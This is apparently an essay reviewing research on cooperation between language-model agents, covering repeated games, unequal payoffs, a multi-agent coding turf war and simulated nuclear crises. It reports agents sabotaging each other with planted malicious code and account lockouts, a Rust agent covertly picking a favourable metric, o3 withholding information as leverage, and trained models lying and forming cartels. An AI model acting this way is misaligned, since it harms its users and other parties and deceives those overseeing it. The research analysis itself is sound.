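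*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) considers a rival that might threaten to destroy something a principal values. The principal designs its agent to care just as much about preventing a substitute act that does the principal little real harm, and to respond to both threats in the same way. The rival then has no reason to prefer the harmful threat, and if bargaining fails and it carries out the substitute, the principal loses much less. Unlike a commitment never to give in, this doesn't make the rival worse off, and nobody has to decide whose bargaining position is stronger. But the rival must believe that the agent cares about the substitute, or it will keep making the original threat.

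## Do language-model agents reciprocate, and what happens when payoffs are unequal?

All three views assume that agents reciprocate. Tewolde and colleagues found that language models cooperate far more when a game repeats, but that doesn't show that the models respond to what their partners do. A model could have a habit of cooperating in anything that looks like a lasting relationship. To tell reciprocity from habit, researchers have to see what the model does after its partner defects.

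### Inferring a strategy from moves

A strategy that remembers only the last round is defined by five numbers: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Researchers can estimate these by counting moves in recorded games. But ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift and unconditional cooperation equally well, because these strategies behave differently only after someone has defected.

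Pal and colleagues avoided this problem by describing each possible outcome of the previous round to a model and asking for its next move, fifty times per outcome. They used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and neutral labels for the two moves. The table shows how often four of their five models cooperated, with three textbook strategies for comparison.

| Player | After both cooperated | After being exploited | After exploiting | After both defected |
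|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Grim trigger | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% |

The fifth model, GPT-5, used a strategy between Claude's and win-stay-lose-shift. So all five models reciprocated in some form and differed mainly in how they returned to cooperation.

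The models responded less reliably to the length of the game. Claude and Llama played the same way whether the chance of the game ending after each round was 1% or 50%. Adding a single sentence of instruction had a much larger effect. "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defect almost constantly, while "Think about fair outcomes" made all five models forgiving. Principals often write sentences like these, so two copies of one model could easily end up with different strategies.

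Like GPT-4o, the earlier GPT-4 played grim trigger. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, which also tested GPT-4 in the concert game, found that it never cooperated again in a prisoner's dilemma after a single defection. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* gives comparable figures for models up to early 2026, counting how often each model cooperated after its partner's last move across ten games in which players can cooperate or free-ride.

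| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Most of the larger models clearly reciprocate, and they rarely forgive a defection in the next round. The two small GPT-5 models defect almost regardless of what their partner does. The paper also separates "strict reciprocators" such as Claude from "grudge-holders" such as Gemini 3, but this distinction depends on differences of a few percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro is classed as a grudge-holder with a forgiveness rate of 2.8%, while GPT-4.1 forgave even less often and is classed as a strict reciprocator. The frontier models also played each combination of game and opponent only once.

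Llama 3.3 70B looks like a generous reciprocator in Pal and colleagues' experiment but like the opposite here. The difference may come from pooling the ten games, one of which is about a bar worth visiting only when others stay away. Either way, a model's strategy in one experiment is weak evidence of its strategy in another.

### The same game in different units

Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the predictions of repeated-game theory. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tested whether scaling payoffs changes what language models do. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in English and Vietnamese, with all payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. GPT-4o defected more as the payoffs shrank, and Mistral Large defected more as they grew.

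The same paper used a neural network to classify play by strategy. The researchers trained it on simulated games between textbook strategies with some random errors, and it was right about 94% of the time on such games. They then applied it to games played by a partly different set of models and kept only labels assigned with over 90% confidence. The most common label was win-stay-lose-shift for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%), unconditional cooperation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7%), and tit-for-tat for Mistral Large (29.9%).

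Such labels are weak evidence of how an agent plays. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version with five newer models, ten scales from 0.01 to 1,000, five languages and 10,000 games of ten rounds. Each model played only against itself. This time the researchers first checked whether a game exactly matched a textbook strategy, and used a neural network only when that check didn't settle the label. About 95% of the tit-for-tat labels and 97% of the win-stay-lose-shift labels went to games that matched no textbook strategy. In all five models, an agent's next move depended more on its own last move than on its partner's. Qwen3 235B even cooperated slightly less after its partner had cooperated.

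The units strongly affected how often some models cooperated. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% of its moves at its least cooperative scale and 91% at its most cooperative. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranged only from 37% to 45%.

Each prompt had a line telling the agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. Strangely, at the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at every scale.

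Misreading penalties as rewards could produce this. Both experiments state the payoffs as penalties to minimise: 2 each if both cooperate, 6 each if both defect, and 0 for a lone defector whose partner gets 10. An agent that takes these numbers for rewards still faces a prisoner's dilemma, but with the two moves swapped. The move the researchers count as cooperation then earns a higher reward whatever the partner does, so a selfish agent would choose it. This explanation is a guess, and Han and colleagues' design can't separate the several causes they consider. But the 2025 experiment had already produced a suspected case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, prompted in Vietnamese at the smallest scale, seemed to be maximising its penalties. If the guess is right, two agents can read the same payoffs in opposite ways even when the game is symmetric.

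### Generous and extortionate partners

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, took a more direct approach by pairing language models with partners whose strategies were known. The partners used zero-determinant strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. A player using one of these strategies cooperates with probabilities chosen to fix the relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does.

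Two of the four partners were extortionate. The harsher one opens with a defection, cooperates 69% of the time after mutual cooperation and 54% after exploiting its partner, and never cooperates after its partner defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player that always cooperates with it averages about 1.9 a round, while the extortioner averages 3.7. A player that always defects holds both to about 1. The two generous partners always cooperate with a cooperator and forgive some defections.

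Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each partner. SODE then subtracts the model's cooperation rate with extortionate partners from its rate with generous ones. It also subtracts the model's cooperation rate after being exploited from its rate after mutual cooperation, a difference that would be 1 for tit-for-tat.

| Model | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after being exploited |
|---|---|---|
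| Qwen3-8B | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| gemma-3-12b-it | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Gemma, Olmo and Llama hardly distinguished between generous partners and extortioners, and Llama cooperated somewhat more with the extortioners. Qwen did best, but it often defected on generous partners too. In its reasoning, it treated the partner's chance of cooperating as fixed and compared the payoffs for a single round, which always favours defection. When Jung and colleagues added a sentence reminding Qwen that the best move now may not give the highest total, its score rose from 0.53 to 0.80, but the same sentence did not help Llama.

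SODE counts a low score as a failure because people tend to punish extortion even when doing so leaves them worse off. But a player that cares only about its own long-run points should cooperate with the extortioner, since 1.9 is better than 1. It should also cooperate with the generous partners, so it would score close to zero on both measures. A high score therefore shows that a model refuses an unequal split, which depends partly on its standard of fairness. A low score could mean that the model is passive or that it is maximizing its own points.

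These five models are small, but in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found similar rigidity in five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. In their game, six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund ends below 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. Paying an equal share makes sense for the group only if p is above 1/2. But four of the five models paid about an equal share at every positive p, and four also paid when p was zero, when paying could only leave them with fewer units.

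Huynh and colleagues also tested single models with five scripted partners that never contributed. The group could not reach the target, so the best response was to contribute nothing, but no model did. Six copies of such a model playing together look like successful reciprocators, as would a group of agents that always contributed their share.

### When one agent values the resource more

Nearly all of these games give both players the same payoffs. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) is one of the few papers with unequal payoffs. Its agents, mostly copies of Google's Gemini Pro, ran in separate sessions and knew only their own payoffs.

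In one of the two games, the agents bid for shares of a fixed resource. Each gets a share in proportion to its bid and pays what it bid, so if both halve their bids, the shares stay the same and both save money. The agents learned to bid low, but the prompt had explained the benefit of both bidding low, suggested a low bid as a signal and told them to punish a partner that exploited them. This is evidence that the agents can follow a reciprocal strategy once a principal has described it, which is a weaker result than if they had discovered one themselves.

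The other game is Cournot competition, a standard model of firms choosing quantities. Agent i's payoff is

πᵢ = bᵢxᵢ − xᵢX

where xᵢ is its own quantity, X is the total quantity, and bᵢ is its valuation, or what a unit is worth to it. One can picture two buyers in a market where the price per unit equals the total number of units they buy. Each buyer's purchases then raise the price for the other.

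Suppose both valuations are 15. If agent 2 buys x₂, agent 1's best reply is (15 − x₂)/2. When each buys 5 units, both are making their best reply and each gets 25. If both hold back to 3.75 units, each gets about 28.1. But if only one holds back, the other can buy 5.625 units and get 31.6, while the one that held back gets 21.1. This is essentially a prisoner's dilemma in which agents can defect by different amounts.

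When Yao and colleagues told the agents to maximise only the current round's payoff, the agents settled on the selfish quantities. With a goal that covered all rounds and a hint that both could gain, they started at 5 units each. Agent 1 then cut its purchase to 4, agent 2 followed a round later, and by the fifth round both were buying 3.75. When the researchers made the partner raise its purchase to 5.625, agent 1 responded by buying 5. Its best reply would have been about 4.7, so it gave up roughly 0.1 points to lower its partner's payoff by about 1.8. Once the partner cut back sharply, agent 1 returned to 3.75. This is mild, forgiving reciprocity, although the agent returned to its selfish quantity near the end of the game.

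Yao and colleagues summarise the behaviour in a formula. Each agent acts as if it were maximising

Vᵢ = πᵢ + θᵢπ̂ⱼ − (γᵢ/2)(xᵢ − xⱼ)²

Here π̂ⱼ is agent i's estimate of its partner's payoff, θᵢ is the weight it gives to that payoff, and γᵢ is the weight it gives to buying equal amounts. A θᵢ of 1 means the agent gives its partner's payoff the same weight as its own. The formula is a useful description, but one move isn't enough to determine both weights. Yao and colleagues have to fix one to calculate the other, so the exact values deserve little confidence.

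The researchers made the agents unequal by varying the gap b₁ − b₂. When the gap was small, the agents still bought similar amounts and stayed below their selfish quantities, but when it was large, they played roughly their selfish best replies. Cooperation ended abruptly rather than declining gradually as the gap grew. In the formula, an agent stops matching its partner once doing so lowers its payoff by more than a fixed tolerance.

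Yao and colleagues don't report how large the gaps were, where the change happened or how many runs they made, but the game is simple enough to work out what a sensible agent would do. Suppose agent 1's valuation is still 15 and agent 2's is 12.

| Arrangement | Quantities | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish best replies | 6, 3 | 36, 9 |
| Equal quantities | 3.75, 3.75 | 28.1, 16.9 |
| Each cuts its selfish quantity by a sixth | 5, 2.5 | 37.5, 11.25 |
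| Highest total payoff | 7.5, 0 | 56.25, 0 |

Agent 1 now gets less from equal restraint than from selfish play, even at 3.75, the equal quantity that suits it best. More generally, the most that agent 1 can get from equal quantities is b₁²/8, while selfish play gives it (2b₁ − b₂)²/9. Selfish play is better for agent 1 once agent 2's valuation is more than about 6% below agent 1's. One would therefore expect a sudden change from an agent that treats equal quantities as the only form of cooperation and stops cooperating when selfish play gives it more.

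The agents could still have cooperated another way, by each cutting its selfish quantity by a sixth. Both would gain, and patient agents could sustain this by threatening to return to selfish play. On the first view, reciprocity should have survived the gap, but it apparently did not. However, the agents only returned to selfish play and didn't drive each other's payoffs below that level, as the feuding agents in the second view would.

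Unequal valuations also create the other kinds of disagreement. A utilitarian wants agent 2 to buy nothing, which nobody would accept without a payment. The agents can also misjudge each other's valuations, because according to Yao and colleagues, an agent that doesn't know its partner's valuation assumes it equals its own. Agent 1 then expects both to cooperate at 3.75 units (a quarter of 15), and agent 2 expects both to cooperate at 3. If agent 1 sincerely holds back to 3.75, agent 2 sees it taking 25% more than it should and has a reason to retaliate. The experiment can't show which of these problems ended cooperation, because widening the gap between valuations makes all of them worse at once.

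In games with more than two agents, the agents cooperated when they saw each other's quantities, but behaved erratically when they saw only the total. An agent can calculate its own payoff from the total, but can't tell from it whom to reward or punish.

### What these games can and cannot show

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, argues that matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma are weak evidence of how deployed agents behave. Much of this argument is sound, because a deployed agent writes messages, uses tools and works through long tasks in which nobody has labelled the moves. The prisoner's dilemma is also so widely discussed that a model may be repeating what it has read about it. And if changing the units can move a model's cooperation rate from 27% to 91%, the rate in one experiment can hardly predict what the model will do with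 a real contract.

The main defence of simple games is that their best replies are known. In a realistic negotiation, it is hard to say whether an agent conceded because its partner had, because it misread the contract, or because it always concedes. Huynh and colleagues had to calculate when paying was pointless before they could show that models paid from habit. Because the best replies are known, matrix games can expose failures, but they are less able to certify success. A model that can't tell a generous partner from an extortionate one over thirty rounds gives us no reason to trust it with a harder version of the task, but a model that can may still fail outside the game.

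More importantly for this question, none of these experiments varies one agent's reading of the payoffs independently of the other's. Han and colleagues come closest by giving each agent its own cooperative or selfish persona and hiding it from the partner, but both agents still have the same payoffs. *The Memory Curse* (2026), which also tests how many past rounds the players should see, includes a trust game that gives its two roles different payoffs but doesn't make the agents disagree about them.

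A better experiment would change one thing at a time. It could use the example game from earlier, in which mutual cooperation pays 3 and 2:

| Condition | Payoffs | Beliefs about the partner | Standard of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Equal | Correct | Both utilitarian |
| Unequal payoffs | Example game | Correct | Both utilitarian |
| Mistaken belief | Example game | One agent has the wrong table for its partner | Both utilitarian |
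| Disputed standard | Example game | Correct | Agent 1 utilitarian, agent 2 egalitarian |

The games should have no known last round, and the agents should come from different developers. Researchers should state payoffs as rewards and repeat each condition with the rewards in different units. Outside the game, they should ask each agent what it thinks its partner gains and whether the partner's last move was a defection. Some agents should also face a scripted partner that defects every fifth round and cooperates otherwise, to test whether they treat a regular claim differently from greed.

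If the first view is right, cooperation should survive in all four conditions as long as the punishments are long enough to deter agent 2. If the second is right, the agents should retaliate repeatedly under the disputed standard, even though both know all the payoffs. If the third is right, letting the agents change their standard should end most of that retaliation. If cooperation collapsed when only the payoffs were unequal, that would suggest inequality alone could have produced the sudden change Yao and colleagues saw.

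## Do agents with incompatible goals escalate?

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents, all copies of the company's Claude models, did ordinary software work under instructions that happened to conflict. The experiment had no payoff table and no moves labelled as defection. A behaviour the company had noticed in real use inspired the design.

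### Three agents and one server

In each run, three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) in a different programming language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. The agents worked from separate virtual machines (simulated computers) but could all change the server. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 groups per model and watched each group for up to four hours.

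With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down the others' programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's.

Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, and as settled by passivity if all but one refused to continue. A truce required all three agents to agree on a resolution. Some runs never settled. With Mythos 5, one of the newest models, 98% of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. *When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post from Hyrax, which sells code-review software, reports that 61% of Sonnet 4.6 runs and 60% of Opus 4.6 runs were settled by force. Most runs with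 Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours.

### How the truces came about

Each agent was following a user's instructions, and none had set out to obstruct anyone, but in hypergame terms each believed it was playing against a saboteur. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

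In the runs that ended well, the agents worked out that the others simply had conflicting instructions. They left messages for each other in the project's files and the notes attached to code changes. In many of these runs, they apologised for the sabotage, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

This resembles the perceptual dilemma, in which two agents defect because each wrongly expects the other to exploit it. Correcting that mistake was enough to resolve the dilemma because both agents liked mutual cooperation best. Here, the agents still wanted three different languages after they understood each other, so they also needed a way to choose one.

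In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents chose a language by holding a tournament. They compared how well the application performed in each language, and the winner took over the code. Anthropic quotes the private reasoning of a Rust agent that expected Rust to win such a contest and thought that proposing one was its best legitimate route to success. The agent also looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and at one point reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and stopped trying to follow their users' instructions.

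This is roughly what the third view recommends, except that the agents wrote the rule themselves and nobody enforced it. Performance and the experience of the people who will maintain the program are both reasonable grounds for choosing a language. The Rust agent was in a similar position to the selfish agent that poses as an egalitarian, because its partners could check the test results but not why it had proposed that test.

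### What the agents' users got

Suppose each of the three users values a backend in the language they requested at 10, the existing Python version at 5, a version in another new language at 4, and a broken server at 0. If each language is equally likely to win, a tournament is worth (10 + 4 + 4)/3 = 6 to each user, so all three would prefer it to keeping Python or to a conflict that breaks the server. But if the chosen measure guarantees that Rust wins, the other two users get 4 each, less than the 5 they would have got if all the agents had stopped and left the Python version in place.

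The agents can't know these values without asking. A truce that refers the question to a human lets the users settle it, whereas a tournament commits them to a result without consulting them. Both count as truces, so the 98% figure doesn't measure how often the users would have been consulted.

Anderson (2026) writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that developers want an agent to keep to its assigned task when a group of other agents pulls it towards another one. But an agent that keeps to its task too stubbornly may end up in a turf war, and one that gives it up too readily is easier to draw into collusion. Peace between agents can also harm outsiders, as when agents in a separate Anthropic test agreed to keep prices up.

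### Retaliation or clearing an obstacle

According to the second view, agents punish what they take to be defections. The turf war is consistent with this view, but an agent with no interest in punishment might have behaved the same way. If another agent's program kept replacing its own, it could shut that program down just to finish its task. In a game with stated payoffs, one can sometimes recognise punishment because the punisher gives up points to lower the other's score. These agents had a task but no stated payoffs, so that test isn't available.

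Agents can also do a lot of damage without retaliating. In another Anthropic test, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. When they had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Each agent may only have been trying to get its own jobs through.

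Anthropic describes no control conditions for the turf war. The following three would help, each replacing the rival agents with something scripted.

| Condition | Prediction if agents retaliate | Prediction if agents only clear obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's finished version occupies the server, but the rival never attacks anyone's work | Little sabotage | Agents remove the rival's version |
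| An automatic backup, with no agent behind it, keeps restoring the Python version | Agents treat it more mildly than a rival who does the same | Agents treat it the same as a rival |
| A rival deletes something the agent doesn't need, then permanently loses access to the server | Agents damage the rival's work in return | Agents ignore the rival |

The third condition is the cleanest test because harming the rival doesn't help with the task, and the rival has lost access, so the agent has no future attack to prevent. Researchers could also tell the agents at the start that other users had given different instructions, to see how much of the conflict came from the mistaken belief in sabotage. Another useful variation would be to change how much damage a scripted rival does and measure how much the agent does in reply. Anthropic describes the sabotage in the experiment as increasingly aggressive,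 which could mean that the agents answered each attack with a worse one, or only that they tried stronger methods when milder ones failed.

The experiment also used three copies of one model in every run, and copies tend to act alike. In a different test, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. A Mythos 5 agent that is ready for a truce therefore probably faces two others that are ready too. As with Stastny and colleagues' agents, success in self-play is weak evidence of success with unfamiliar agents. The truce rate might be much lower if one Mythos 5 agent met two copies of Opus 4.6.

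### Whether more capable agents make peace sooner

Greater skill made the Mythos models better at both attacking and making peace. Newer Claude models settled faster, but Anthropic cautions that the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict productively. In some runs, one agent won by force, the lockout was then reversed, and all three agreed to a truce.

An agent that can lock others out also weakens the main safeguard of the first view. Reciprocity deters defection because the victim can retaliate later, and a victim without access can't. Suppose agent 1 in the example game attacks a partner that answers any defection with permanent defection. With probability ℓ the attack disables agent 2, and agent 1 gets 5 in every round from then on. Otherwise agent 1 gets 5 once, and both defect afterwards. With δ = 0.9, the attack is worth

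5 + 9 × (5ℓ + 1 − ℓ) = 14 + 36ℓ,

compared with 30 for cooperating. Agent 1 therefore does better by attacking if ℓ is above 4/9. For agent 2, which gains less from cooperation, the threshold is only 7/27, or about one in four. Patience doesn't help much, because even for an extremely patient agent the thresholds rise only to 1/2 and 1/3.

By this reasoning, a selfish agent that had locked its rivals out would have kept them out. Yet in some of the Mythos runs the agents later reached a truce, and fear of retaliation by the locked-out agents doesn't easily explain that. The winners may have expected their users to object, or training may have given them some regard for other agents' work.

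Training is also a rival explanation for the differences between models. Anthropic doesn't say whether it trained Mythos 5 to cooperate with other agents, but such training can matter a lot. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model began lying to competitors, forming cartels and threatening rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training and to training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when the company left both out for Opus 4.8.

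The newer models look less impressive in a test where agents shared a goal. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game together. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code, but many conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Agents can often avoid conflict by working separately, but those in the turf war couldn't because they shared a single server.

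*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studied agents whose goals did not conflict. Ten copies of a model played for 20 rounds. Each copy always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held at the start. Agents could request information, send copies of what they had, and submit finished tasks. A public directory listed who held what. Agents neither lost nor earned revenue by sending information, and every agent had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completed about 204 tasks per run by always requesting what it needed, answering every request and submitting finished tasks.

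To find out why groups fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system made all the requests, a poor result suggested that agents had failed to share. When it answered all the requests, a poor result suggested that agents had failed to ask or to submit their work. The table gives the proportion of the 204 tasks that groups completed.

| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Replies automated |
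|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 did the work almost perfectly when information arrived automatically, but very badly when the group depended on its replies. GPT-5-mini showed the same pattern. The case against o3-mini is weaker, because its agents answered about 95% of requests in normal play. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when the system made the requests automatically, so there may have been more requests than it could handle.

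The private reasoning of o3 helps explain its result. About 39% of its recorded thoughts mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything, much like the cautious version of tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its partner. If all ten agents wait for someone else to share first, nobody gets anything. Here a reciprocal strategy blocked cooperation even though the agents had the same goal and lost nothing by sharing.

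Small changes had large effects on output. A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece of information sent nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the maximum. Hiding public messages, the agent's own earlier thoughts and the other agents' revenue raised GPT-5-mini's output by 49% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%. Some models may have treated the task as a contest partly because they could see how much the others were earning.

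Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation. The correlation between a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, and its group's output was 0.16. But with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data are consistent with a strong correlation in either direction. The comparison of o3 with o3-mini still shows that a stronger model can do worse than a weaker one from the same company. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study provides little evidence about whether the improvement among newer Claude models is part of a general trend.

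### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also had language models play the leaders of rival states. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) cites two 2024 studies. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Payne objects that such studies usually involve a single decision or simple payoffs, which leaves little room for reputation and learning.

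Payne's own simulation used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the numbers Payne assigned to them to measure escalation. The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation.

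| Model | Nuclear threats or alerts (125+) | Tactical nuclear use (450+) | Threat of a strategic strike (850+) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it reached that level twice when random accidents made its chosen actions more severe. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

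The rules encouraged much of this. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a side with enough territory won. Payne also cast one side in each game as the aggressor. Each side could gain territory only at the other's expense, and every game had a winner, so they had little to gain from the mutual restraint that reciprocity is meant to protect.

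Some of the escalation was clearly unprovoked. GPT-5.2 usually held back in games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played against other models. In Payne's reading, its opponents exploited this restraint, escalating because they trusted it not to respond aggressively. When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, neither side went beyond nuclear threats in 40 turns.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had deadlines. The median of the highest levels it reached rose from 175 to 900, and it won six of eight games against the other models. In one game it kept to major conventional operations on turn 18, then chose a nuclear campaign on turn 19, just before the deadline. The approaching deadline explains this change better than anything its opponent had just done, and repeated-game theory predicts such behaviour when players know which round is the last.

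It is harder to tell whether the models answered escalation with escalation. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of tactical nuclear uses. Payne takes this as evidence that threats usually provoke counter-escalation. But an opponent that didn't de-escalate may have been continuing with its existing plan, and the 25% means little without the rate after milder actions for comparison.

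The accidents allow a better test. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of being one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen, and only the side that took the action knew it was an accident. About 86% of games had at least one accident. Because the accidents were random, one could compare the opponent's next move after an accident with its next move when the model made the same choice and no accident occurred. If the opponent escalated more after accidents, it must have been responding to the act itself.

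Recognising a spiral of misunderstanding did not reliably stop it. In a game against Gemini, Claude observed that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In a game against itself, Claude recognised a dangerous spiral but launched a large nuclear campaign, reasoning that backing down would look weak to rivals around the world. The Mythos 5 agents had better options when they recognised their misunderstanding. They could ask a human to decide, or agree between themselves on a new way to settle the dispute. Payne's players had to keep choosing from the same list of actions, under rules that rewarded the more severe one.

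## Does communication help, and what does deception do to repeated play?

The coding agents in Anthropic's turf war ended many of their conflicts by leaving each other written messages. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because sending them doesn't lower the sender's payoff or bind anyone, which also makes them easy to fake. Whether they help depends on whether the recipient has reason to believe them and whether both agents agree on what a message commits them to.

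### When costless messages are credible

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that, roughly speaking, a message that doesn't directly affect payoffs is believable when the sender and receiver want similar things, and conveys less as their interests diverge. Economists have tended to assume either that talking leads people to an efficient outcome or that nobody should believe such messages, and the paper rejects both views.

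Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, gave the standard model for messages about facts. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver takes an action that affects both. Suppose agent 2's principal needs between 0 and 100 units of some part, with every number equally likely, and only agent 2 knows the number. Agent 1 decides how many to deliver and wants to match the need exactly, but agent 2 always wants 10 more. Each agent's loss is the square of the distance between the delivery and the number it wants.

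If agent 1 believed exact requests, agent 2 would add 10 to each. Agent 1 would learn to subtract 10, agent 2 would start adding 20, and the requests would soon mean nothing. But a vaguer message can be honest. Suppose agent 2 reports only whether the need is below or above 30, and agent 1 delivers the middle of the reported range, 15 or 65. When the need is exactly 30, agent 2 wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Agent 2 prefers 15 when the need is below 30 and 65 when the need is above 30, so it never gains by lying.

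If agent 2 wanted only 2 extra units, it could honestly report which of five ranges the fact lies in, with boundaries at 4, 16, 36 and 64. If it wanted 25 or more, agent 1 could learn nothing from its messages. Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that the sender reveals only which range the fact lies in, and that in the most informative equilibrium the receiver does better as the two agents' preferences become more similar.

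An agent's announcement of what it will do is credible if the agent would want to carry it out once its partner believed it, and would not want the partner to believe it if the agent planned something else. In a single round of the example game, "I will cooperate" from agent 2 meets neither condition. If agent 1 believed it and cooperated, agent 2 would get 4 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. Agent 2 would also want agent 1 to believe the announcement and cooperate even if agent 2 planned to defect.

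In the concert game, "I am going to Bach" is credible if only agent 1 speaks, because neither agent gains from a mismatch. It is less useful if both speak at once and want different concerts. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, showed that cheap talk in such games achieves partial coordination, but never complete coordination if the agents' interests conflict even slightly.

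Communication helps only partly in the concert game. If each agent picks a concert at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent, they match 44% of the time and average rewards of 1.33 for agent 1 and 0.67 for agent 2. Suppose both first announce a concert, go there if they named the same one, and otherwise choose at random as before. In equilibrium, agent 1 announces Bach 80% of the time and agent 2 does so 20% of the time. They then match 62% of the time and average 1.87 and 0.93. Both do better than without talking, but each still gets less than it would if both went to the concert it likes less. A rigid utilitarian and a rigid egalitarian wouldn't gain even this much, because each would learn the other's standard and go to its own concert anyway.

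Repetition makes promises more credible because a partner can punish a lie later. If both agents are patient enough for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium, each wants to keep a promise to cooperate. Messages can also help agents settle on one of the many arrangements that reciprocity could sustain, a choice the folk theorem leaves open.

### How often language models keep their word

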